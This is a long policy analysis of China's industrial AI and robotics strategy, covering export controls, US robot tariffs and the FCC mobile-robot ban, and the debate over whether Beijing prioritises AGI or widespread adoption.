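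Distillation is a common technique and isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice in talks with the United States in July. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official describes distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors.

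Public evidence doesn't establish how much distillation has contributed. A model trained on another's answers may copy its style and some of its reasoning, but developers still have to build the underlying model, and Chinese labs have published many of their own methods for this. The dispute has nonetheless moved towards penalties. China's commerce ministry objected in October to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

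Factories also use distillation to make small models for their own machines. They don't need an American company's consent if the large model they start from is open and its licence permits distillation, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's does. But if Chinese labs depend on distilling American models and lose access to them, later open models might improve more slowly, which could affect factories too.

### China's draft controls on AI exports

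On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, which the commerce ministry's announcement divides into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 are in solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, which companies could export only with a licence.

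The catalogue already covers some AI technology. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts that the ministry restricted technology for personalised recommendations and for AI interfaces in August 2020, three weeks after an executive order by President Trump. The new draft goes much further and sets numerical thresholds, many of which Rong Zhihui (2026) lists in the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*.

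| Treatment | AI technology or use |
|---|---|
| Banned | Large models trained on "core" national data; high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work; AI that generates malicious code |
| Restricted | Large models trained on "important" data; models with 2 trillion parameters or more, trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, or ranked in the world's top ten; advanced agents; some AI chip designs; AI that helps find software flaws |
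| Automatic licence | New open-source releases; computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad; chip manufacturing abroad; joint research using foreign resources |
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source releases or papers; use through websites, apps or programming interfaces; small versions of models on users' devices |

A foreign company could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model online. The Chinese developer would need a licence to move the model itself abroad, for example to a customer's servers. The ministry told Xinhua that deployment on the developer's own foreign cloud could qualify for an automatic licence.

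Existing open models are exempt even if they exceed the thresholds. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but Rong expects the draft to have no real effect on their open versions. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the thresholds but is closed, so it doesn't get this exemption. Developers would have to apply for the automatic licence for future open releases. Approval should be almost immediate, according to the ministry, but officials would learn of a release in advance and could tighten the procedure later.

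The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export and the draft is not aimed at any country. It says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, says in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the catalogue can stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the catalogue could be a response to Western "sovereignty" requirements for AI and robotics.

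Rong traces part of the policy to Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. China's planning ministry blocked the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Companies must now register any sale, foreign licence or change to foreign control involving a listed technology before it goes ahead. This temporary requirement began on the day China announced the proposed controls and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

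### What the draft covers in factories

None of the draft's four AI groups is specifically for robots or factory systems, but the draft could still cover some industrial software. One threshold applies to systems in which at least 60 agents work together at the same time, with further conditions on speed and consistency. If enough of the 2,000 agents at TCL's Guangzhou park cooperate closely, TCL might need a licence to install the same system in a foreign plant.

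The data condition could apply to smaller models. Chinese data law ranks sensitive information as "important" or "core", and MIIT applies these categories to industrial records. A small model trained on sensitive data from chemical plants might therefore need an export licence, even though it is far below the size and computing thresholds.

The 12 solar entries affect factories more directly. They cover ways of making polysilicon, wafers and cells, and some of the equipment. The ministry points out that this technology often leaves China when a company exports, installs or upgrades a production line. A company using restricted technology for such work would need to apply for a licence. The controls do not apply to the finished products.

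Chinese experts quoted by state media present these limits as narrow. Ren Qing, a lawyer in Beijing, told China Daily that the draft covers only core, foundational and advanced technologies and won't unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries (*Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026). Much of the effect will depend on how officials interpret terms such as "important data", since a foreign customer can't easily find out what data a supplier trained its model on.

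### Rare earths and robot motors

China has a stronger position in materials. The motors in robot joints use powerful magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, to keep the magnets strong when the motor gets hot. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. That month Elon Musk said the controls were affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes.

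Beijing went further on 9 October 2025, with export controls on more rare earths and on equipment, lithium batteries and the superhard materials that factories use for cutting and grinding. Some of the rules applied to goods made outside China with controlled Chinese materials or technology, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). The United States has long used similar rules for chips. A Chinese spokesman linked the measures partly to a US rule from ten days earlier that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries.

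The United States then suspended its subsidiary rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and in return China suspended its October controls. China also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths and several other minerals to American users and their suppliers, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. China's April 2025 licence requirement stayed in place, so Beijing could still delay magnet exports to foreign robot makers, while Chinese companies could buy magnets without a licence.

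### What the controls slow down

The controls appear to slow frontier training in China more than industrial use. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast is plausible because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips and Chinese suppliers make too few good ones.

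Chinese labs built models with more than 2 trillion parameters during four years of US controls, but they could rent chips abroad for most of that time, and smugglers brought others into China. Their success is therefore weak evidence that controls would fail if the United States enforced the November rule well and closed the remaining gaps.

Chinese factories' use of AI and robots kept growing under the export controls with no clear sign of a slowdown, although it might have grown faster without them. More Nvidia chips would not solve some of the factories' main problems, such as poor data and a lack of sensors and engineers.

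Industrial agents could change this, because they use large models all day. ZTE's Nanjing factory uses about 9 billion tokens a day. If its agents run on a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token, at two calculations per parameter, they need 9 × 10²⁰ calculations a day. That would take about 50 H200s running at 20% of their rated speed. One factory could get 50 H200s, or a larger number of Chinese chips. A thousand such factories would need the equivalent of 50,000 H200s. That is a quarter of the number of chips Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025, and Huawei's chips are slower than H200s. The factories would also compete for those chips with consumer services such as Doubao.

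## How the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea answer in manufacturing

The United States restricts which chips China can buy, and is now considering limits on what foreign manufacturers can sell to American factories. On 28 October 2026 President Trump declared imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security. The finding covers imports from every country, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, which together supply about two-thirds of the industrial robots the United States imports.

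### The proclamation of October 2026

Trump acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The Commerce Department had opened its investigation on 2 September 2025. Besides robots, it covers computer-controlled machining centres, grinders, presses, industrial furnaces, and laser and water-jet cutters, according to Phoenix News (2026), a Chinese news site. Officials also asked whether foreigners could "weaponize" the machines or their parts, according to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Initiates Section 232 Investigation of Imports of Robotics* (2025).

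The law gave the department until the end of May 2026, 270 days, to report. According to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), Trump received the findings within the 90 days before he signed it, so they were at least about two months late.

Trump accepted the finding but set no tariff. He told the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, to negotiate with whichever trading partners they choose (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). They must update him within 180 days, by 26 April 2027. If the talks fail, or an agreement doesn't work, he may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or create a programme to encourage investment in American production. The proclamation doesn't name China or any other country.

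The delay also suited the administration at home. Earlier in 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's previous tariffs, and he has since relied more on laws that give tariffs a firmer legal basis, such as Section 232. But new tariffs raise prices, and the cost of living was the main issue in November's midterm elections. According to yam News (2026), a Taiwanese site, this was the third time in about three months that Trump had chosen talks after a Section 232 investigation. The other two investigations covered wind turbines and commercial aircraft.

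The United States already charges a duty on some of the machinery. In April 2026 Trump set a temporary rate of 15% on fixed industrial machinery that contains steel, aluminium or copper, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*.

### The argument that automation is military capacity

The administration's security argument has four parts:

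1. The United States needs machine tools and robots to make aircraft, tanks, ships, weapons and munitions.
2. American companies don't make enough of these machines.
3. Importing the rest makes weapons production depend on foreign suppliers.
4. Parts from "certain foreign entities" may have serious cybersecurity flaws.

Artillery shells illustrate the first point. A factory presses hot steel into the shape of a shell and cuts it to size on a lathe, and robots can move the heavy, identical pieces between machines. If an army used shells faster than it had planned, the number of presses, lathes and robots would limit how quickly factories could replace the shells. FDD's *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery* (2025), a submission to the investigation from a Washington think tank, cites shells as a product well suited to robots. It notes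 that in August 2025 the US Army invested more than $600 million in an ammunition plant in Iowa.

Robots help less with other weapons. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, points out in its submission that aerospace and defence factories often make many different products in small numbers, so they must keep changing tools. They also need machines that can insert and thread parts by touch, and robots' touch sensors are not yet good enough for this. More robots would probably raise the output of shells well before that of fighter aircraft.

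The United States makes too few machine tools to meet its own demand. It used $11.4 billion worth in 2025 and imported $5.8 billion worth, according to *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026). To replace all those imports, American builders would have to raise their output by 83%. They make ordinary mills and lathes in volume, but Sun could not confirm that any American company makes precision grinders, small-gear grinders or the heaviest forging presses in volume. Factories use such machines to make the gears, bearings and ball screws in aircraft and robots. Imports of gear-making machines rose by 77% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 10% for machine tools as a whole.

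The gap in robots is at least as wide. The United States has no major company that mass-produces industrial robots, according to *A Time to Act* (2025), a report from the American technology think tank ITIF. The National Association of Manufacturers estimates that 80% of robots bought in the country are imported, DC Journal reports.

### Where American robots come from

The claim about dependence is weaker, at least for China. ITIF gives the value of US industrial robot imports by country for 2024.

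| Made in | Value | Share of US imports |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $237 million | 34% |
| Germany | $148 million | 21% |
| South Korea | $74 million | 10% |
| Mexico | $40 million | 6% |
| China | $30 million | 4% |
| Other countries | $179 million | 25% |

These figures understate China's role somewhat. They are based on where a robot was made, so a Kuka robot built in Germany counts as German even though Kuka is Chinese-owned. They also leave out Chinese parts in robots made elsewhere. CSET warns that data on the robot supply chain are so poor that even estimating American demand is "nearly impossible".

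FDD supports close scrutiny of robot imports but accepts that China's role in the American market is "relatively minor". It attributes the trade deficit mainly to allied countries that invested in robotics for decades. Many of their companies also built factories in the United States and equipped them with robots from home. FDD expects Chinese suppliers to gain market share by charging less. ITIF's *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026) predicts that Chinese robot makers will reach the technological frontier, as Chinese companies have in batteries and solar panels. Both forecasts are plausible, but they are reasons to restrict Chinese robots, not Japanese or German ones.

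A defender of the proclamation could reply that allies aren't an entirely safe source either, because a war in East Asia could disrupt Japanese and South Korean factories and shipping just when the United States needed more machines. But a factory can keep using an imported robot after trade stops, as long as it has spare parts, so stockpiling parts might remove some of the risk more cheaply than building a whole industry. American robot makers would also need foreign parts for years. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems holds 80% of the market for the precision gears it makes, according to CSET.

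The evidence on cybersecurity comes mostly from mobile robots. Researchers found two serious flaws in Unitree's products. One could let an attacker take control of several robots at once, and the other could let a robot spy on its users. FDD calls the flaws backdoors and suspects a pattern of deliberate access, while Unitree says such weaknesses are common across the industry. Whether or not the flaws were deliberate, a tariff would make the robots more expensive without making them more secure. A mandatory security test would address the flaws directly and also catch insecure robots from other countries.

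### What a tariff would cost American factories

A 25% tariff on the industrial robots imported in 2024 would have cost about $177 million if buyers had not changed their purchases. Only about $7 million of that would have been for robots from China.

The effect on a single factory depends on what it buys. Suppose a company pays $80,000 for an imported robot and another $160,000 for grippers, safety fencing and American engineers to install it. The system saves $80,000 a year, so it pays for itself in three years. A 25% tariff on the robot adds $20,000, or about 8%, to the total cost and three months to the payback time. That would put off some buyers but probably not most.

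Machine tools would be a bigger problem. The average imported machining centre cost about $196,000 in 2024, so the same tariff would add $49,000. Sun estimates that Haas, the largest builder in North America, charges about $96,000 on average. Companies that bought imported machines at about twice that price presumably needed more precision or automation than Haas's machines offer. Many would have to pay the tariff or put off the purchase.

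Business groups made similar objections. The manufacturers' association argued that tariffs would raise costs in the near term without adding American capacity. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025) asked the government to exempt parts needed for repairs and to keep lower rates for allies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce shares many of the government's concerns about China, including subsidies and overcapacity, but wants narrow measures instead of a worldwide tariff.

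Tariffs could still attract investment over a longer period. Fanuc, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have announced plans to expand production in the United States. Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis, quoted by Yam News, thinks the proclamation shows where policy is heading even though it sets no tariff. But Sun finds that shortages of skilled people, castings and imported components limit how fast machine-tool builders can grow, and tariffs on components would make growth harder.

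Trump's August 2026 drone tariffs suggest a possible compromise on robot tariffs. They cap the rate at 15% for the EU, Japan and South Korea, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Sets New Drone Section 232 Tariffs*. Companies building drone factories in the United States can import manufacturing equipment free of Section 232 tariffs during construction. Similar terms for robots would reduce the cost to American manufacturers and put more of the burden on China.

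### The ban on new foreign-made mobile robots

Washington has gone further on humanoids and other mobile robots. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio signals, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Companies can't import or sell new models on the list without special permission. The FCC (2026) cited fears that foreign agents could take control of the robots remotely or use them to watch Americans.

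The ban covers connected ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and can sense their surroundings and work at a distance from a person. These include humanoids, robot dogs, many warehouse robots and larger household robots. The ban doesn't cover robots fixed in place, such as welding arms, or models that the FCC approved before 28 July, so most robots in American car factories are unaffected.

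A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of its component costs. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. If a humanoid assembled in Texas contains $40,000 of parts, more than $26,000 worth must be American. Japanese parts count as foreign, just as Chinese ones do, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

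The parts test may have a large exception. It doesn't apply to commercial off-the-shelf products, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a briefing by another law firm, Morrison Foerster. A company might therefore be able to sell a mass-market robot that it assembles in the United States mainly from Chinese parts.

Manufacturers can also apply to the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. They must list their parts and owners and give a plan for moving production to the United States, including how many people they will hire and how much they will invest. The rule formally treats every country alike, but Morrison Foerster thinks a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to get an exemption. For the other types of equipment on the list, most exemptions have gone to companies from the United States and allied countries.

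These rules resemble Chinese policies that Washington has long criticised, such as the old battery rule for electric car subsidies and the demand that foreign train makers share their designs. The United States is asking for factories and jobs rather than designs, but like China, it is using access to its large market to bring production home. In mobile robots, it is using this method while also excluding Chinese products.

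### American support for industrial AI

The United States has done less to support its robot makers than to protect them. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described robotics as essential to national security, and officials cited it to justify the FCC ban. Sidley notes that federal policy on AI models and data centres, by contrast, has leaned towards deregulation. The government has also made robots cheaper to buy by letting companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable income in the first year.

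The United States still has no national robotics strategy, which ITIF says makes it almost unique among leading robot-making countries. The ARM Institute, the country's main public-private robotics programme, has a budget of $30 million. In February 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to create a commission of 18 experts to assess American competitiveness and recommend policies. The commission would have up to a year to deliver an interim report, according to Manufacturing Dive, so the bill would not produce a strategy soon even if it passed quickly.

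The United States has lost a lead in robotics before. The American company Unimation was the world's first robot maker, and a car plant in New Jersey installed the first industrial robot in 1961. More than 100 American robot companies followed. Burnstein (2026) told Congress that the later decline was partly due to workers' fears for their jobs, which he believes discouraged the government from helping American robot makers, while Japan's trade ministry supported Japanese ones. However, Burnstein speaks for the industry, and Japan had other advantages, such as a fast-growing car industry that bought many of the robots.

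Only 8.3% of American manufacturers use robots, according to a federal survey that ITIF cites. ITIF found that in 2022 the United States had 70% of the robots it would expect given American wages. High wages should make robots more attractive, so obstacles must be holding companies back. A tariff would add to these obstacles, while tax relief and help for smaller companies would reduce them.

### China's reply and the dispute over overcapacity

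The Chinese reply to complaints about robot exports is that the machines sell because they are competitive. Chinese robot makers interviewed in GMT8 Press' *The US Department of Commerce has initiated a 232 investigation* (2025) expected the American investigation to have little effect on their business. The import figures support them, since $30 million is a tiny sum for China's robot industry.

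Chinese robots are competitive on price, particularly in simpler jobs. But low prices can also reflect subsidies or companies selling at a loss to win customers, and both are common among China's robot makers. Foreign suppliers still sell most of the robots in China's car factories, even though Chinese makers have the advantage of being local. The case that Chinese robots are competitive is therefore stronger for cheap robots than for advanced ones.

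The wider trade dispute is about overcapacity, meaning that factories can make more than customers will buy at a price that covers costs. Chinese officials have warned of the same problem in humanoid robots. Overcapacity is less obvious in industrial robots, because China still buys many of them from foreign companies.

On 25 November 2026 the United States proposed new tariffs on major trading partners, including China and the EU, over alleged overcapacity, according to AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). Because the United States now makes this complaint against its allies too, European governments have less reason to join an American campaign against Chinese machinery.

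### Europe and Germany

Germany, Japan and South Korea all have more robots per worker than China or the United States, and all three have major makers of robots or robot parts. Their governments mainly support research and the use of robots, and ITIF's account of their programmes from mid-2025 shows how much the funding varies.

The EU's main research fund, Horizon Europe, has nearly $100 billion to spend through 2027 on fields ranging from medicine to climate. The European Commission's robotics programme provided $183 million through the end of 2025, equal to roughly 0.2% of Horizon Europe's budget. The EU wants robots to assist workers rather than replace them, and has focused on healthcare, farming and climate technology as well as industry. These efforts include no target for the number of robots in factories.

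Germany offers about €70 million ($82 million) in robotics research grants through 2026. Companies in any industry can also claim a 25% tax credit for research. German policy emphasises service robots for logistics and manufacturing. German companies such as Schunk and Festo are strong in grippers, which matter for embodied AI because gripping unfamiliar objects is one of the hardest problems in robotics.

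These programmes pay for research but, unlike China's compute vouchers and orders from state-owned companies, do little to create customers. They also don't keep Chinese products out. German companies have reason to be cautious about such restrictions, since China is their industry's largest market.

Some Chinese experts want closer cooperation. Yicai reported in October 2026 that Cui Hongjian, a Europe specialist, had suggested that China could provide the technology and money for smart manufacturing while Europe provides the workers and the market. This would reverse the arrangement of earlier decades, when European companies brought technology to China and found cheap workers there. It could help European factories automate sooner, but it would also give European robot makers a strong competitor at home.

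### Japan and South Korea

Japan has less need than the United States to keep out Chinese industrial robots. Imports account for only 2% of the robots it installs, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World*. Japanese companies make 38% of the world's robots, according to an industry estimate cited by DC Journal. Many of these companies sell to China, so a trade conflict could cost them more in lost exports than they would gain from protection at home.

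The Japanese government has concentrated on areas where robots are still rare. Its New Robot Strategy, which ran from 2016 to 2020, covered farming, healthcare and infrastructure. The Moonshot programme that followed is investing $440 million in ten technology goals up to 2050, one of which involves robots that learn and act by themselves. This is a small sum for so many goals and years, so Japan's main strength in industrial AI is its existing companies, especially those that make the gears and motors in other countries' robots.

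South Korea's approach is the closest to China's. In 2008, it passed a law to promote intelligent robots, and it has since issued a series of national plans. The fourth plan, for 2024 to 2028, provides $2.2 billion for robots in manufacturing and services and aims to deploy one million robots by 2030. Like many Chinese targets, this target measures the number of robots deployed rather than what they achieve.

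South Korea passed its robot law seven years before Made in China 2025, so it can't have copied this from that plan. Japan had also announced a "new industrial revolution driven by robotics" in 2014. China differs in how much public money it spends and how many local governments add to it. South Korea's plan averages about $440 million a year for its whole robotics industry. Chinese governments spent more than half that amount on humanoids and related items in the first six months of 2026.

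## Whether China is competing for general AI or for widespread use

Other governments have mostly treated China's factories and its AI labs as separate problems, responding to the factories with tariffs and to the labs with chip controls. Analysts disagree about how the two are related. Some think Beijing mainly wants to use AI across the economy and has little interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Others think AGI is a central goal of the Chinese state, and that spreading AI through industry supports that goal.

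### The case that use comes first

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He thinks they want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries and services at once.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers instead compete by trying to get more out of each chip, for example with models that use only some of their parameters for each token. They also give models away to win users, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models. And they build AI into phones, cars and robots, where China's electronics suppliers give them an advantage.

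The structure of each economy may explain part of the difference. In a working paper summarised in HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire argue that Americans, with a service economy and plentiful private capital, see AI as a way to amplify office work. China's greatest scale is in manufacturing, so its officials treat AI as an input to production.

Some senior Chinese figures make the same case. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, contrasts China's practical aims with an American interest in philosophical questions about superhuman intelligence. Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which praised open-source AI and promised cooperation with other countries, also fits this view. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, host Jordan Schneider concludes that Chinese leaders see AI as a "normal technology", something to make cheap and export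 like other goods. He adds that they could change their minds quickly if a Chinese lab built a model that frightened them.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the American technology executive Alvin Graylin compares the rivalry to the stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. He says the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares, the smaller but reliable gains from using AI in factories and hospitals. The comparison assumes that one country can't build superintelligence alone, which many American labs dispute. It also assumes that no one in China is trying to build it.

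### The case that AGI is central to state strategy

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025), a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, argues that the Party treats widespread use and AGI as "mutually reinforcing" and has not chosen one over the other. On this view, widespread use brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China its own supply of the most capable AI. Johnson cites a series of official texts, some of which are stronger evidence than others. The table adds a passage from the 15th Five-Year Plan, which came out after Johnson's article.

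| Date | Who | Wording or content | As evidence of an AGI goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | State Council | "Data-driven general artificial intelligence" models and theory | Weak: the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI |
| 2023 | Beijing city government | "Exploring new paths toward AGI" | Strong, but for one city |
| April 2025 | Shanghai's economic commission | Five branches of AGI research, including embodied and brain-inspired AI | Strong, but for one city |
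| June 2025 | MIIT | "General large models" alongside industry models | Weak: a general-purpose model need not be AGI |
| August 2025 | State Council | AI Plus targets for devices and agents | Weak: a smart watch could count |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Explore pathways" towards AGI | Clear, but exploratory |

Johnson reads the AI Plus opinions as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark. That goes too far, because China could meet the AI Plus targets with ordinary phones and software. Johnson also takes a prediction by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as a sign of what the Party believes. Wu called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the "ultimate goal", but Alibaba is a private company that sells AI services.

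The five-year plan is better evidence. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the planners mention AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so here the term can't simply mean models with many uses. Yet AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, and none of the headline indicators measures progress towards it. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" means believing that AGI is coming soon and will change everything.

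Local programmes also vary in whether they pursue AGI. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which tries to build agents with human-like cognitive abilities and so does AGI research by any definition. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in 2023 with "general AI" in their names, but these were for applications, and Anhui offered subsidies to winners who set up business in the province. Chinese officials have long attached fashionable labels to ordinary investment schemes, so the number of such programmes is a poor measure of how many people are working on AGI.

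### What the labs want

Several of China's leading developers want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2025 that the lab was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that also handle images and other kinds of data. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, has described a fourth route, in which an AI system acts in the physical world and learns from the results. Zhang said this shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public, so some of it may have been meant to attract investors.

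Qian finds that many Chinese scientists share Zhang's view. Leading American labs expect to reach AGI mainly through software, with models that are good at coding helping to write their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could be fast because it requires building only data centres. The Chinese approach also needs robots, sensors and time, because robots can practise physical tasks only as fast as the tasks can be carried out. It suits a country that has many factories and too few chips. Qian suspects that the scientists' belief in this approach and the country's constraints have shaped each other, and that the American focus on software likewise reflects the resources American labs have most of.

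Labs can do frontier AI research without describing it that way. MiniMax, a Shanghai company with a reputation for caring mainly about sales, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed records of its own work back into training. Both projects resemble early steps towards recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used that term, and the institute presented its research as a contribution to AI Plus. Counting mentions of AGI in Chinese documents will therefore miss some frontier work, and it will also wrongly include some application contests.

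Scientists also influence the state. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical world, briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo. A year later, the five-year plan's passage on AGI listed embodied AI and groups of cooperating agents, much as Chinese scientists had been doing.

However, competition seems to drive most of the labs' daily decisions. Graylin argues that no ministry planned China's wave of open models, and that Alibaba released its models to attract cloud customers, DeepSeek to recruit researchers and MiniMax to win over developers. The government can still step in, and it has pushed some labs to make new models run well on Chinese chips before release.

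### What Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 add

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026 and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived the argument. The Wire China said the releases shocked people who had thought Beijing's interest in using AI meant Chinese labs were not focused on the frontier.

The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) is stronger than the evidence. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of tests, for building the visible parts of websites, but Schneider noted that it still couldn't match Anthropic's Mythos models at hacking. Estimates of the overall gap vary. Chan put it at "several months or more" in April, and Graylin at two to three months. Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (2026) quotes a manager at Alibaba's cloud business as saying China was "100 days behind". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos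 Moment* reports that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie predicted in June that China would have a model that matched Mythos by the end of the year.

Prices show that Chinese labs aren't all pursuing the same strategy. A million output tokens cost $15 from K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, compared with $50 from Fable, according to Fortune (2026). A company interested only in cheap, good-enough AI for factories would have little reason to build K3, which is expensive by Chinese standards and too large for most plants to run.

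K3 therefore refutes the claim that Chinese labs have given up on the frontier, but it is much weaker evidence about the state's aims. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Its backers, which include Alibaba and Tencent, would have had good commercial reasons to fund a frontier model regardless of the five-year plan.

### A choice for Beijing, a constraint for the labs

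American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. China's planners expect about $118 billion a year of new investment in computing networks to 2030, less than a fifth of what those four companies planned for 2026.

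Low spending could mean that China doesn't want AGI or that it lacks the means to pursue it. The second explanation fits the labs better. They have too few advanced chips, and Chan told Scientific American that "they talk about it all the time". The shortage also makes open models more attractive, because a lab that can't serve every customer can still gain influence when other companies run its model.

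After Washington began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying them, to protect the market for Chinese chips. Beijing accepted slower progress at its best labs in return for a stronger chip industry later. If it had expected AGI within a year or two, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, it would have bought every H200 it could.

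Beijing may still want AGI despite that decision. Johnson argues that the Party wants AGI under its own control, and a government with that aim might well insist on domestic chips first. Arcesati describes a compromise in which companies may use some foreign chips for demanding work while Huawei catches up. But the policy is hard to reconcile with a rush to build AGI. The evidence fits a government that puts widespread use and self-reliance first and keeps AGI as a longer-term option, and a handful of companies that would pursue AGI faster if they had the chips.

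Neither country's approach is complete, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. American growth depends heavily on investors' hopes for frontier AI. Outside data centres and related equipment, the US economy barely grew in the first half of 2025. China spreads support across whole industries, which builds capacity but cuts profits. Its electric car makers' profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. The two countries also depend on each other, since American companies use Chinese open models and 286 Chinese companies are listed on American exchanges.

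### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that China would be right to put widespread use of AI ahead of invention, but that it is badly prepared to achieve this. Ding studies how general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power. These technologies raise productivity across an economy only after many businesses have adopted them. Adoption takes decades because companies need complementary inventions, new skills and new ways of working. In an interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding contrasts this "diffusion marathon" with the "innovation sprint" towards AGI that many people in Washington have in mind.

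Widespread use of AI could matter more to an economy than inventing the most capable system. Suppose one country invents an AI system that makes a company 40% more productive, but only 5% of its economy uses it. Productivity across the economy rises by an average of 2%. If a rival's weaker copy raises productivity by 20% and half its economy uses it, the rival gains 10%.

Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that analysts overrate China, as they once did the Soviet Union, because they count patents, papers and research spending. By 1970 the Soviet Union led the world in research spending as a share of its economy and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Yet its productivity growth was already slowing, and one comparison of countries across nine fields ranked it first for pioneering new technologies and last for putting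 them to use.

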